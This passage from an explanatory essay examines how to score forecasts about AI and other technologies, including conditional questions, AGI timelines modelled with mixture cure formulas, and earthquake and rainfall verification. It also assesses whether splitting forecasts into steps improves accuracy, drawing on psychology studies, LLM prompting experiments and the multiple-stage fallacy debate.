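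The total Brier score depends on how the organiser divides the prediction and on the order of the questions. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that an AI system will be cheap and a 90% chance that, if it is, its builder will be American. The same person gives a 60% chance that the builder will be American and a 60% chance that, if so, the system will be cheap. These beliefs are consistent, since both orders give a 36% chance of a cheap American system. If the system turns out to be both, the total log score is 1.02 in either order, but the total Brier score is 0.37 if the organiser asks about price first and 0.32 if the builder comes first.

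Adding Brier scores doesn't encourage dishonesty, though. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that a sum of proper scores for different parts (a composite score) is itself proper. An organiser can therefore use Brier scores for the parts and compare the totals of people who answered the same questions in the same order, although those totals aren't scores for the whole prediction.

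The log score's drawback is its infinite penalty for being certain and wrong. Forecasters are tempted to be certain about feasibility, and a single "0%" on something that a laboratory later demonstrates would permanently ruin a forecaster's record. Greenberg's solution is to cap the probability a forecaster may state. With limits of 1% and 99%, the worst possible score on a question is 4.6.

### Questions that become void

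If AI can't do the job, the questions about cost and use are void and only the feasibility question is scored. A scores 2.30 and B scores 0.69, which equal their log scores for the ending "AI can't do the job". The scores for the parts therefore still add up to the full score when the later questions are void.

Metaculus has used pairs of conditional questions since 2023. One example in its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) is whether the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put the chance at 56% if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, and at 44% if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value fell below $1 trillion, only the 44% forecast would count, and the site would score it like a forecast on any other question that resolved yes.

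*Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) contains a short proof that a question that counts only if a condition is met still rewards honest answers. Suppose a forecaster believes that the condition has probability h of being met and that, if it is met, the event has probability c. A void question scores zero, so the expected Brier score for answering q is h times what it would be if the question were sure to count. Multiplying by h doesn't change which q is best, so the forecaster's best answer is still c.

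But h does affect how much a forecaster expects an error to hurt their score. B thinks there is a 45% chance that the question about use will count (0.5 × 0.9), so B has less than half the usual incentive to think hard about it. A forecaster who gives feasibility 1% has almost none. Sceptics may therefore answer questions about adoption less carefully than believers do, even when both are honest.

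The organiser also has to add the scores rather than average them. Suppose there are only two questions, feasibility and cost, and the cost question counts only if AI can do the job. If the organiser reports each person's average over the questions that counted, the feasibility score makes up half of the average when AI can do the job and all of it when AI can't. Feasibility errors therefore count double when the answer is no, so someone who believes there is an 80% chance that AI can do the job would do best by stating 67%. Over hundreds of questions the distortion is tiny, but for a single prediction it's large.

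Conditional bets create a similar problem in betting markets that set prices with a scoring rule. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) found that when someone bets on one event given a second, only logarithmic rules leave the market's probability of the second event unchanged. Under any other rule, a bet that firms will adopt AI if it works would also change the market's probability that it will work, even though the bettor expressed no view on that.

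The three questions in the example also leave a gap, because they cover wide use only if the system is cheap. If most firms bought an expensive system anyway, the outcome would still count as "it can, but it's expensive", and nobody would get a score for predicting that firms would buy it. An organiser who cares about adoption itself needs a fourth question about whether most firms will use AI that can do the job but costs more than a person. The chain rule still works, because the new question only splits the expensive outcome into two.

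### Whether and when

Dates create a further problem because "never" is a possible answer. A forecaster who thinks a technology probably won't arrive, but will arrive soon if it does, can't express that view with a single median date.

Medical statisticians face the same problem. After treatment for cancer some patients relapse and others never will, and a patient who is still well could belong to either group. The standard solution is the mixture cure model, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952:

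S(t) = (1 − p) + p × S₀(t)

S(t) is the probability that a technology hasn't arrived by time t, and p is the probability that it ever will. S₀(t) is the probability that it hasn't arrived by time t, given that it eventually will. S₀ falls from 1 to 0, so S falls from 1 and levels off at 1 − p.

In 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI researchers, economists and superforecasters, collected forecasts for both halves of this formula. Between 20 April and 11 May, panel members estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. According to Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance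 by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

With p = 0.8, the formula turns the experts' answers into the chances below.

| Year | Chance that AGI has arrived, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance that it has arrived | If it hasn't arrived by then, chance that it still will before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 67% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 50% |

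The two answers together imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The survey's summary gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which readers could easily take to mean a 50% chance by that year. An overall chance of 50% requires 62.5% in the second column, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

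These figures are rough because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three panellists put the chance that AGI will ever arrive at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it ever does, at 20%, 50% and 60%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 19%, 40% and 24%, and the median of those is 24%. Forecasting Research could avoid this error by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

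The LEAP question separates whether AI will meet a standard from when it will, but it still combines several claims. To count, AI must be on sale and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, be better than top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks for at most five times the human price. The 20% chance of "no" therefore includes worlds where AI never becomes that good, worlds where it does but costs six times as much as a person, and worlds where its makers don't sell it.

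### Why p should fall, and why it's hard to measure

The last column of the table comes from Bayes' rule. After t years without the event, the chance that it will still happen is

p × S₀(t) ÷ [(1 − p) + p × S₀(t)].

For 2050 this is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.67, so someone who held the experts' median views and saw no AGI by 2050 should still think that it will probably arrive. By 2065 they should think the chance is even. The excuse that "only the timing was off" is therefore reasonable at first, but a forecaster who stated p and the dates in advance has also committed to how quickly it weakens.

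The formula assumes that the only news is that AGI hasn't arrived, but in practice there is other evidence. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, added a new Anthropic model to its benchmark. The model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three hours. The panel's median forecasts for the best model at the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. News like this can raise p or bring the dates forward in a year when AGI doesn't arrive.

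Scores can't easily separate forecasters who doubt a technology will ever arrive from those who expect a long wait. Suppose forecaster C gives it a 50% chance of ever arriving and thinks that, if it does, each of the next 20 years is equally likely. Forecaster D is certain it will arrive and thinks each of the next 40 years is equally likely. Both give each of the next 20 years a 2.5% chance, so their total log scores over those 20 years will be identical, whatever happens.

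If the technology arrives in year seven, C scores 0.69 on whether it arrives and 3.00 on when, while D scores 0 and 3.69. Both totals are 3.69. Publishing only the timing scores would make C look like the better forecaster, and publishing only the scores for whether it arrives would favour D.

Doctors have the same difficulty when a trial has not run for long. A patient who is well when the study ends may be cured or about to relapse, and the data are the same either way. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, explain that statisticians can estimate the cured share only if the study lasts longer than the slowest relapse would take. In their leukaemia example, seven years of data show the share of patients still well levelling off, with no relapses or deaths for more than a year before the end. If the same data are cut off after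 one year, the share is still falling, with no sign of levelling off. The tutorial also cites a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates, in which early estimates of average survival could differ meaningfully from later ones in an unpredictable direction.

One test, by Selukar and Othus, divides S₀(t) by S(t) and accepts the model only if the ratio is below 0.05. With the LEAP figures, S₀ would have to fall to about 1%, so the model could not pass the test until 99% of the experts' expected arrival dates had gone by.

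Doctors can watch hundreds of patients and see the curve level off, but technology forecasters have only one history of AGI. They can't estimate p from that history, so they have to use other technologies or the kind of evidence that METR collects.

An organiser can score the timing without waiting until 2100 by asking each January whether AGI will arrive that year, if it hasn't already. The chain rule applies to years as well as to parts, so the yearly log scores add up to the score for the whole forecast. Someone who held the experts' median views would have a total score of −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 by the end of 2039 if AGI hadn't arrived by then.

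### Easy questions and reference forecasts

Feasibility questions are often the easiest, since many concern things that a laboratory has almost done already, and they can make a forecaster's overall record look better than it should. Suppose a forecaster gives 99% to ten easy feasibility claims that all come true and 80% to two diffusion claims that both fail. The easy claims score 0.01 each and the diffusion claims 1.61 each, where lower is better, so the average is 0.28. Someone who says 50% to everything averages 0.69. The first forecaster appears far more skilled, even though saying 50% would have scored better on both hard questions.

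The usual remedy is to subtract the score that a reference forecast would have received on the same question. Weather forecasters use the event's long-run frequency as the reference, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the climatological forecast. In designing an app that trains people to give well-calibrated probabilities, Greenberg used a random guess as the reference so that a user who knows nothing gets zero points.

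A random guess is a bad reference for technology claims because it gives 50% even to things that everyone knows will happen. Each easy answer of 99% would then score ln(0.99 ÷ 0.5) = 0.68, and ten of them would outweigh the two failures. A better reference gives higher probabilities to the easy claims. If it gives 99% to the feasibility claims and 50% to the diffusion claims, the forecaster gains nothing on the ten feasibility claims and loses 0.92 on each of the two diffusion claims.

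Old technology forecasts rarely offer a clear long-run frequency, as the disagreement over Mullins's random-guess model showed. The organiser could instead use a simple trend or the median answer from a separate group as the reference, provided the forecaster can't influence it. Subtracting a fixed number from a proper score leaves it proper, but other ways of comparing forecasters may not. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) showed that a score seismologists had borrowed from pari-mutuel gambling, in which forecasters in effect bet against each other, is proper only in a special case.

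A reference forecast doesn't change the gap in scores between people who answer the same questions. If the reference gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three claims in the example, A scores 0.07 better than it and B scores 1.32 worse, so they are still 1.39 apart. The reference matters when forecasters choose their own questions, as pundits do.

### Weights and partial credit

The chain rule gives every part equal weight, which users may not want. Someone responsible for safety might count feasibility three times, because a dangerous ability matters as soon as it exists. A weighted sum is still proper if the organiser fixes the weights in advance, but it no longer equals the log score of the full outcome. In the example, if AI has done the job cheaply and few firms have used it, cost would need nearly 13 times the weight of the other two parts for B to come out ahead.

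Someone who chooses the weights after seeing the results can favour the parts that went well. Any single grade for a forecast with many parts depends on weights, including the aggregate grade for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a later section examines.

Giving partial credit to a compound claim changes what the forecast means. Suppose two of the three parts came true and a judge marks the claim as two-thirds right. A and B both gave the compound claim 36%, so their squared error falls from 0.13 to (0.36 − 0.67)² ≈ 0.09, and they still tie. But a forecaster who expects such marking should state the share of parts they expect to come true, not the chance that all of them will. That share is (0.9 + 0.72 + 0.36) ÷ 3 = 66% for A and 44% for B. The "partly true" grades in the *State of AI Report* have the same weakness if anyone turns them into numbers. Scoring each part separately gives credit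 for the parts that came true and avoids this problem.

### Earthquakes: number, place and size

Seismologists already score forecasts in parts. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) tests forecasting models only on earthquakes that happen after researchers submit the models. Its organisers divide a region into small cells, and each model forecasts the number of earthquakes in each cell.

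*Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) describes four tests. The number test compares the total number of earthquakes with the forecast. The space test covers where they happened, and the magnitude test covers how big they were. The likelihood test uses the log score of the entire forecast.

The likelihood test turned out to be the least informative. It rejects a model only if the model's actual score is worse than its expected score, and the expected score gets worse as the model predicts more earthquakes. A model that predicts far too many can therefore pass trivially. To fix this, the evaluators added a version that takes the actual number of earthquakes as given and tests only their locations and magnitudes. This is the same step as asking about cost on condition that the technology works, and it solves a similar problem, because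 an error in one part had kept the joint score from showing how good the other parts were.

Separate tests also show which claims are missing from a forecast. *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) ran the CSEP tests on daily forecasts from three models. The magnitude test applied only to ETAS, a statistical model of how earthquakes trigger others, because the other two don't forecast magnitudes.

Seismologists compare models by the difference between their log scores, which they call the information gain. Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, compared five models of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, over 8,993 cells and 5,514 days. The reference model, LM, had a gain of 0.93 per earthquake over the weakest model, which means it gave each earthquake roughly 2.5 times the probability, on average.

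The winner depended on the scoring rule. LM had the best squared-error score, 0.8407 against 0.8421 for a weighted blend of three models. The blend had the best score under a rule closely related to the log score, 2.69 against 2.71, but that lead was not statistically significant. Brehmer and colleagues prefer the second rule because it emphasises small probabilities, and decisions about earthquakes, such as whether to evacuate a town, depend on small probabilities.

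The same is true of dangerous AI abilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 2% chance that an AI system will be able to help design a pathogen, another gives 0.1%, and the system turns out to have that ability. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.96 and 1.00, but their log scores are 3.9 and 6.9.

### Rain: structure, amount and place

Rainfall forecasters began to score the parts of a forecast separately because the ordinary score, squared error, favoured bad forecasts. Suppose a map has four squares, with 10 mm of rain in the third and none elsewhere. A forecaster who predicts 10 mm in the fourth square and none elsewhere scores 200, made up of 100 for the rain missed in the third square and 100 for the rain wrongly predicted in the fourth. Predicting no rain anywhere scores 100, and predicting 2.5 mm in every square scores 75. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster ranks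 last despite predicting the right amount of rain only one square from where it fell.

This is called the double penalty, a term that *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) traces to Ebert in 2008. The paper also notes that a shift in time has the same effect as a shift in place.

In the same year Wernli, Paulat and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, proposed scoring the structure, amplitude and location of rainfall separately over an area such as a river basin. *SwAIther-Precip* (2026) explains the three scores. Structure compares the shapes of the rainy patches. It is positive if the forecast patches are too wide and flat, and negative if they are too small and peaked. Amplitude is the difference between the forecast and actual average rainfall, divided by the mean of the two, so a forecast of twice the actual rain scores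 (2 − 1) / 1.5, or 0.67. Location measures how far the forecast rain is from the actual rain. A perfect forecast scores zero on all three. In the four-square example, the displaced storm scores zero for structure and amplitude but not for location.

Forecasters still use this method on new AI models. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) reports on an AI system that forecasts Swiss weather on a one-kilometre grid. The system's amplitude error was near zero in summer and winter, so it got the seasonal amounts of rain about right, but its structure scores showed that it failed to reproduce how the rain was arranged in space. It could be used to estimate how much water will reach a reservoir over a season, but it is less reliable for predicting whether a storm will be wide and gentle or small and violent.

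Technology forecasts incur the double penalty when each question covers a single year, such as "Will it arrive in 2027?", "Will it arrive in 2028?" and so on to 2040. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the technology will arrive in 2030, another is certain that it never will, and it arrives in 2033. The first gets a Brier score of 1 for 2030 and 1 for 2033, a total of 2. The second is wrong only about 2033 and scores 1.

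The result reverses if the questions are "will it have arrived by the end of 2027?", "by the end of 2028?" and so on. The first forecaster is now wrong about 2030, 2031 and 2032 and scores 3, while the one who said "never" is wrong about every year from 2033 to 2040 and scores 8. Each year of error adds one point, so a small miss adds fewer points than a large one. Adding up Brier scores in this way gives the ranked probability score, which Brehmer and colleagues list among the proper scoring rules.

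## Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

Scoring the parts of a forecast separately shows which part was wrong. Splitting could also make the forecast more accurate, if thinking about each part leads forecasters to a better probability for the whole. Either benefit can occur without the other. For example, forecasters whose accuracy doesn't improve still learn more from five scores than from one. Researchers have tested the effect on accuracy with students, professional analysts and language models, and the results are mixed.

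### Detailed stories seem too likely

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments that give one of the best reasons to split a forecast. They described a woman named Linda as outspoken, concerned about discrimination and trained in philosophy, then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy, which means judging a combination of things to be more probable than one of its parts.

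Professional forecasters also rated two world events together as more likely than one of them alone. At a congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave a reason for suspending relations, so the combination seemed more than three times as likely.

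Predictions about AI often include a reason, which can make them sound likelier. "AI will become cheap and most firms will replace their accountants with it" can sound likelier than "most firms will replace their accountants with AI". Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will become cheap, and a 30% chance that most firms will replace their accountants if that happens, has to accept an 18% chance of both. Multiplying makes the numbers consistent, but if the 60% and the 30% are bad estimates, so is the 18%.

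### When errors cancel

Splitting also helps people estimate quantities they know little about. In 1988 MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people to estimate figures such as the number of cigarettes Americans smoke in a year. Some got no help, and others got a partial or complete recipe for what to estimate (population, the share who smoke, cigarettes per smoker) and how to combine the answers. People with more complete recipes gave more accurate answers and agreed more with one another.

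Splitting a forecast works because errors in different factors partly cancel, since some guesses are too high and others too low. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten, while each of three simpler guesses is typically wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the product of the three guesses is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. The advantage disappears if people can already make a good direct guess.

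Henrion, Fischer and Mullin found no such gain in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). They asked people to estimate quantities of the kind listed in almanacs. People either estimated a quantity directly, estimated components the experimenters had chosen, or chose their own components. For each quantity they gave a middle estimate and a range, including a value they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding.

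Neither kind of splitting significantly changed the accuracy of the middle estimates or the calibration of the ranges, but splitting did reverse the direction of the errors. Both groups were overconfident. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, with the truth often above their 99% point, while people who split the question tended to guess too high, with the truth often below their 1% point.

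These were quantities, but the parts of an AI prediction are mostly yes-or-no events. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 yes-or-no general knowledge questions. The students estimated the probability of a related event, and then the probability of the answer if that event was true and if it was false. The researchers combined these estimates mathematically. The combined estimates were more accurate than direct ones, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire.

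For AI accountants, the method might use a fall in price as the related event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will become cheaper than an accountant, a 40% chance that most firms will use it if so, and a 5% chance that they will use it if not. The overall chance of wide use is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 26%, an average of the 40% and 5% chances weighted by how likely each case is. Treating the fall in price as a required step would mean multiplying only 0.6 by 0.4, which leaves out the chance that most firms will use AI even if it costs as much as an accountant or more.

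The difference also affects random error, which *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* analyses with a mathematical model. Suppose each answer is typically off by ten percentage points in either direction. Averaging two independent answers with equal weights cuts the typical error to about seven points. Multiplying three answers of 80% gives 51%, with a typical error of about 11 points, so the product is no more reliable than a direct guess. The business students' results are therefore weak evidence for multiplying steps.

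There is little direct evidence on forecasting by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with a control group. Splitting helped in two studies that did. Edmundson found in 1990 that people extended a series of past figures more accurately if they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random part separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson found in 2005 that estimating the effects of several special events one at a time also improved accuracy. But splitting past figures into trend and season is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events that have never happened. The review also cites a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or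 if answering many questions tires people.

### Listing more cases raises the total

In their 1994 support theory, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and that more detailed descriptions bring more evidence to mind. Listing the cases within an event therefore tends to raise the total probability people assign to it.

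In one experiment, Stanford students estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. Some students put "natural causes" at 58%. Others gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single answer was 32% and the separate answers added up to 53%. The separate answers therefore came to 126% in total, when they should have come to 100%.

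Listing many ways for an AI prediction to fail tends to lower a forecaster's probability, and listing many ways for it to succeed tends to raise it. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who defends splitting, suggests checking that the probabilities are consistent. For example, someone who gives 50% to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they think any war would have to be with both countries at once.

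### What happens when language models split questions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different prompts helped four AI models from 2024 forecast more accurately. The models answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. The researchers compared the Brier scores from 37 prompts with those from a plain request for a probability. Lower scores are better, and the models' averages ranged from 0.208 to 0.227.

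| Instruction | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 | No |
| Split the question by time | −0.008 | No |
| Split the question into events | +0.007 | No |
| Make a Fermi estimate (multiply rough guesses) | +0.008 | No |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | Yes, worse |

Splitting a question into events made almost no difference to accuracy. Many of the questions had little to split, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than a week before. The Bayesian prompt probably made the models overconfident. Their forecasts with that prompt were on average 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request.

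In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues added two of OpenAI's early reasoning models and tried a prompt that superforecasters had written. The model had to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the event if each one were true, and then give a final answer. This resembles the business students' method, but it made the forecasts significantly worse, by 0.023. One difference is that the researchers combined the students' answers with a formula, while the AI models had to combine their own.

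*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with newer models, in which an AI agent researched three to five smaller questions before forecasting each of 500 main ones. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. However, the agent researched the smaller questions two days after the main ones, so some of the gain may have come from fresher news. The agent also used the smaller questions to gather information about the main question, rather than to split it into steps that all had to happen.

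Other systems combine many pieces of evidence and assume the pieces are independent. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes one that starts with the odds of an event and multiplies them by a number for each new factor. Suppose the odds are 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and three news reports each double them. The odds become 2 to 1, a 67% chance. If all three reports repeat the same rumour, the odds should double only once, to 1 to 2, a 33% chance.

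*CHAIN* (2026) contains an extreme case. The system found 39 chains of causes that could lead to an event and, treating them as independent, calculated a 99.999% chance that at least one would succeed. An average chance of about 26% per chain is enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.74³⁹ ≈ 0.99999). The same model had given the event 35% when asked directly. The system blended the 99.999% with a more cautious estimate to reach a final forecast of 84%, and the event happened. One success doesn't justify the 99.999% figure, because the chains probably shared many causes.

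### Ten steps to 0.4%

Multiplying a long chain of probabilities, by contrast, pushes a forecast down. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, did this for a contest whose judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and required it to be in large-scale use by 2043. They gave each step a probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded. They also gave figures for 2100.

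| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Someone invents a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not needed |
| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
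| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The cost step lowers the overall probability most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and that computers in 2023 were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most about 100-fold within 15 years, which leaves a large gap unless AGI needs far less computing than a brain.

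Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own numbers and warned that it would be hard to get above 10%. Even if all five technical steps were certain, the other five would multiply to 38%, which is below the most optimistic judge's estimate. They asked whether their method was a trick, since multiplying ten uncertain numbers almost always gives a small one, and pointed to the 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that it can give high answers.

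The 2100 figure shows that the method doesn't force a low answer, but not that the ten figures for 2043 are right. The median expert answers in the LEAP survey imply a 20% to 40% chance by 2043 of meeting a lower standard that requires no physical work and has a looser limit on cost. Dropping the robot step from the chain raises its estimate only from 0.4% to 0.7%, so physical work explains little of the gap.

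They also argued that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They listed 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and noted that someone who weighted them equally would start from 2 ÷ 22 = 9%. They admitted that a list with the numbers reversed would give 91%. Support theory predicts this problem, which makes the length of a list poor evidence about the future.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

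The best-known objection to splitting a forecast into many stages comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he argues that someone can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president.

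Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2% by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ = 1.6%), according to a passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015). *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the stages as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them, so Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

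Trump's victory alone doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because 2% events do sometimes happen. But Silver later wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). Yudkowsky gives three reasons why chains like Silver's produce probabilities that are too low.

**The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded.** Trump's chance of winning enough delegates was low in August 2015, but it was much higher if he had already won the early votes. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) points out that every candidate faced similar hurdles. If each of the 17 had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although somebody had to win.

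The missing factor is correlation, the tendency of steps to succeed or fail together. If two steps each have probability p and their correlation is r, the chance of both is p² + r × p(1 − p). When p is 50%, the chance of both is 25% if r is 0, 37.5% if r is 0.5 and 50% if r is 1.

The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 20% chance. Before the campaign, his estimated chance of passing any particular stage would be 50%, as Silver assumed. But passing one stage would be evidence that he was strong, so it would raise the estimated chance of his passing the next.

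| Chance per stage if strong / if weak | Correlation between two stages | Chance of passing all six | Chance of passing the last two after passing four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 70% / 30% | 0.16 | 6% | 48% |
| 80% / 20% | 0.36 | 13% | 64% |
| 90% / 10% | 0.64 | 27% | 81% |

With the 80% and 20% figures, Trump's overall chance is 13%, in the middle of the range that Silver later thought appropriate. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the same answer if each one is the chance of passing that stage given that Trump passed the earlier ones. These probabilities rise from 50% to 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%, so the mistake is to use 50% for every stage. The same rule of probability makes the log scores of the parts add up.

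If the ten figures for 2043 ignored correlation, the true chance could be as high as 16%, the probability of the least likely step. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their figure for each step already assumes success in the earlier ones. For example, they expected chip factories to be built far faster if AGI was close than if it wasn't. Correlation can also lower the combined probability, and they thought progress towards AGI would make wars and heavy regulation more likely.

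They don't seem to have adjusted every step. They counted one technology-slowing depression in about 200 years of American history, which gives a 10% chance in 20 years, and used the same 10% for a world on track for AGI. That step barely affects the total, but it shows how easily a forecaster can leave today's odds unadjusted.

Yudkowsky doubts that people can make the adjustment even when they know about it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than seeing one. A note below the repost of his text applies this to Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival research more likely to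 succeed.

**A chain of steps may leave out other ways to reach the same outcome.** It counts only the futures in which every listed step happens. In a forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic illustrated the problem with the paper's ten steps using five random quantities. Their sum has a 50% chance of being above average, because a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. The chance that all five are above average is only 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In the same way, better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, and more capable AI could make up for clumsier robots.

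Sanders answered that their method multiplies conditional probabilities. The critic replied that this doesn't help, which is true in his example because the five quantities are independent. The conditional probabilities are therefore all 50%, and the product is still 3%. Conditioning corrects for correlation between steps, but not for including a step that isn't necessary.

The critic also noted that the chain includes events that could delay AGI, such as wars, but none that could speed it up. Suppose there were a 5% chance that some overlooked route, such as a government crash programme, would produce transformative AGI by 2043 if the chain failed. The total would then be 0.4% + 99.6% × 5% = 5.4%, more than 13 times as high as the original 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept the steps general to avoid ruling out other routes. That is fair for the first step, which covers any algorithm,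 but less so for steps that specify robots or more chips.

**People avoid numbers close to 100%.** If the right figure for each of ten steps is 95% and a cautious person says 85%, the product falls from 60% to 20%. Yudkowsky notes that the markets' 74% for Trump's last two stages required something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident. He adds that people who want a low answer will be tempted to list more steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains how the same error can make a forecast too high. Listing many alternative routes to an event and giving each a moderate probability makes the event look almost certain, as it did with the 39 chains.

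### What defenders of long chains reply

Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's cryonics estimate a "ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that the other routes to revival people had suggested were far less likely than the main one. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and decided in advance how high the probability would need to be for him to sign up. He accepts that it is really hard to imagine several surprising successes and update fully on them, and says this is a reason to trust such estimates less.

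Kaufman's best example of a chain that works is the conversion funnel, which online businesses use to predict how many visitors will buy something. They multiply the share who click on a product by the share of those who put it in their basket, and so on. Each share is automatically conditional on the step before, because only people who clicked can reach the basket. Kaufman says these estimates do a lot better than guessing the final rate directly. But businesses can measure each share on thousands of visitors, and nobody has similar data for the steps to AGI.

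The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, accepts that the fallacy is a concern. But in the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he argues that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. The Istanbul experiment illustrates this problem. Since both errors occur, a low product and a high direct guess can each be wrong, and a forecaster who gets both should look for the step that explains the gap.

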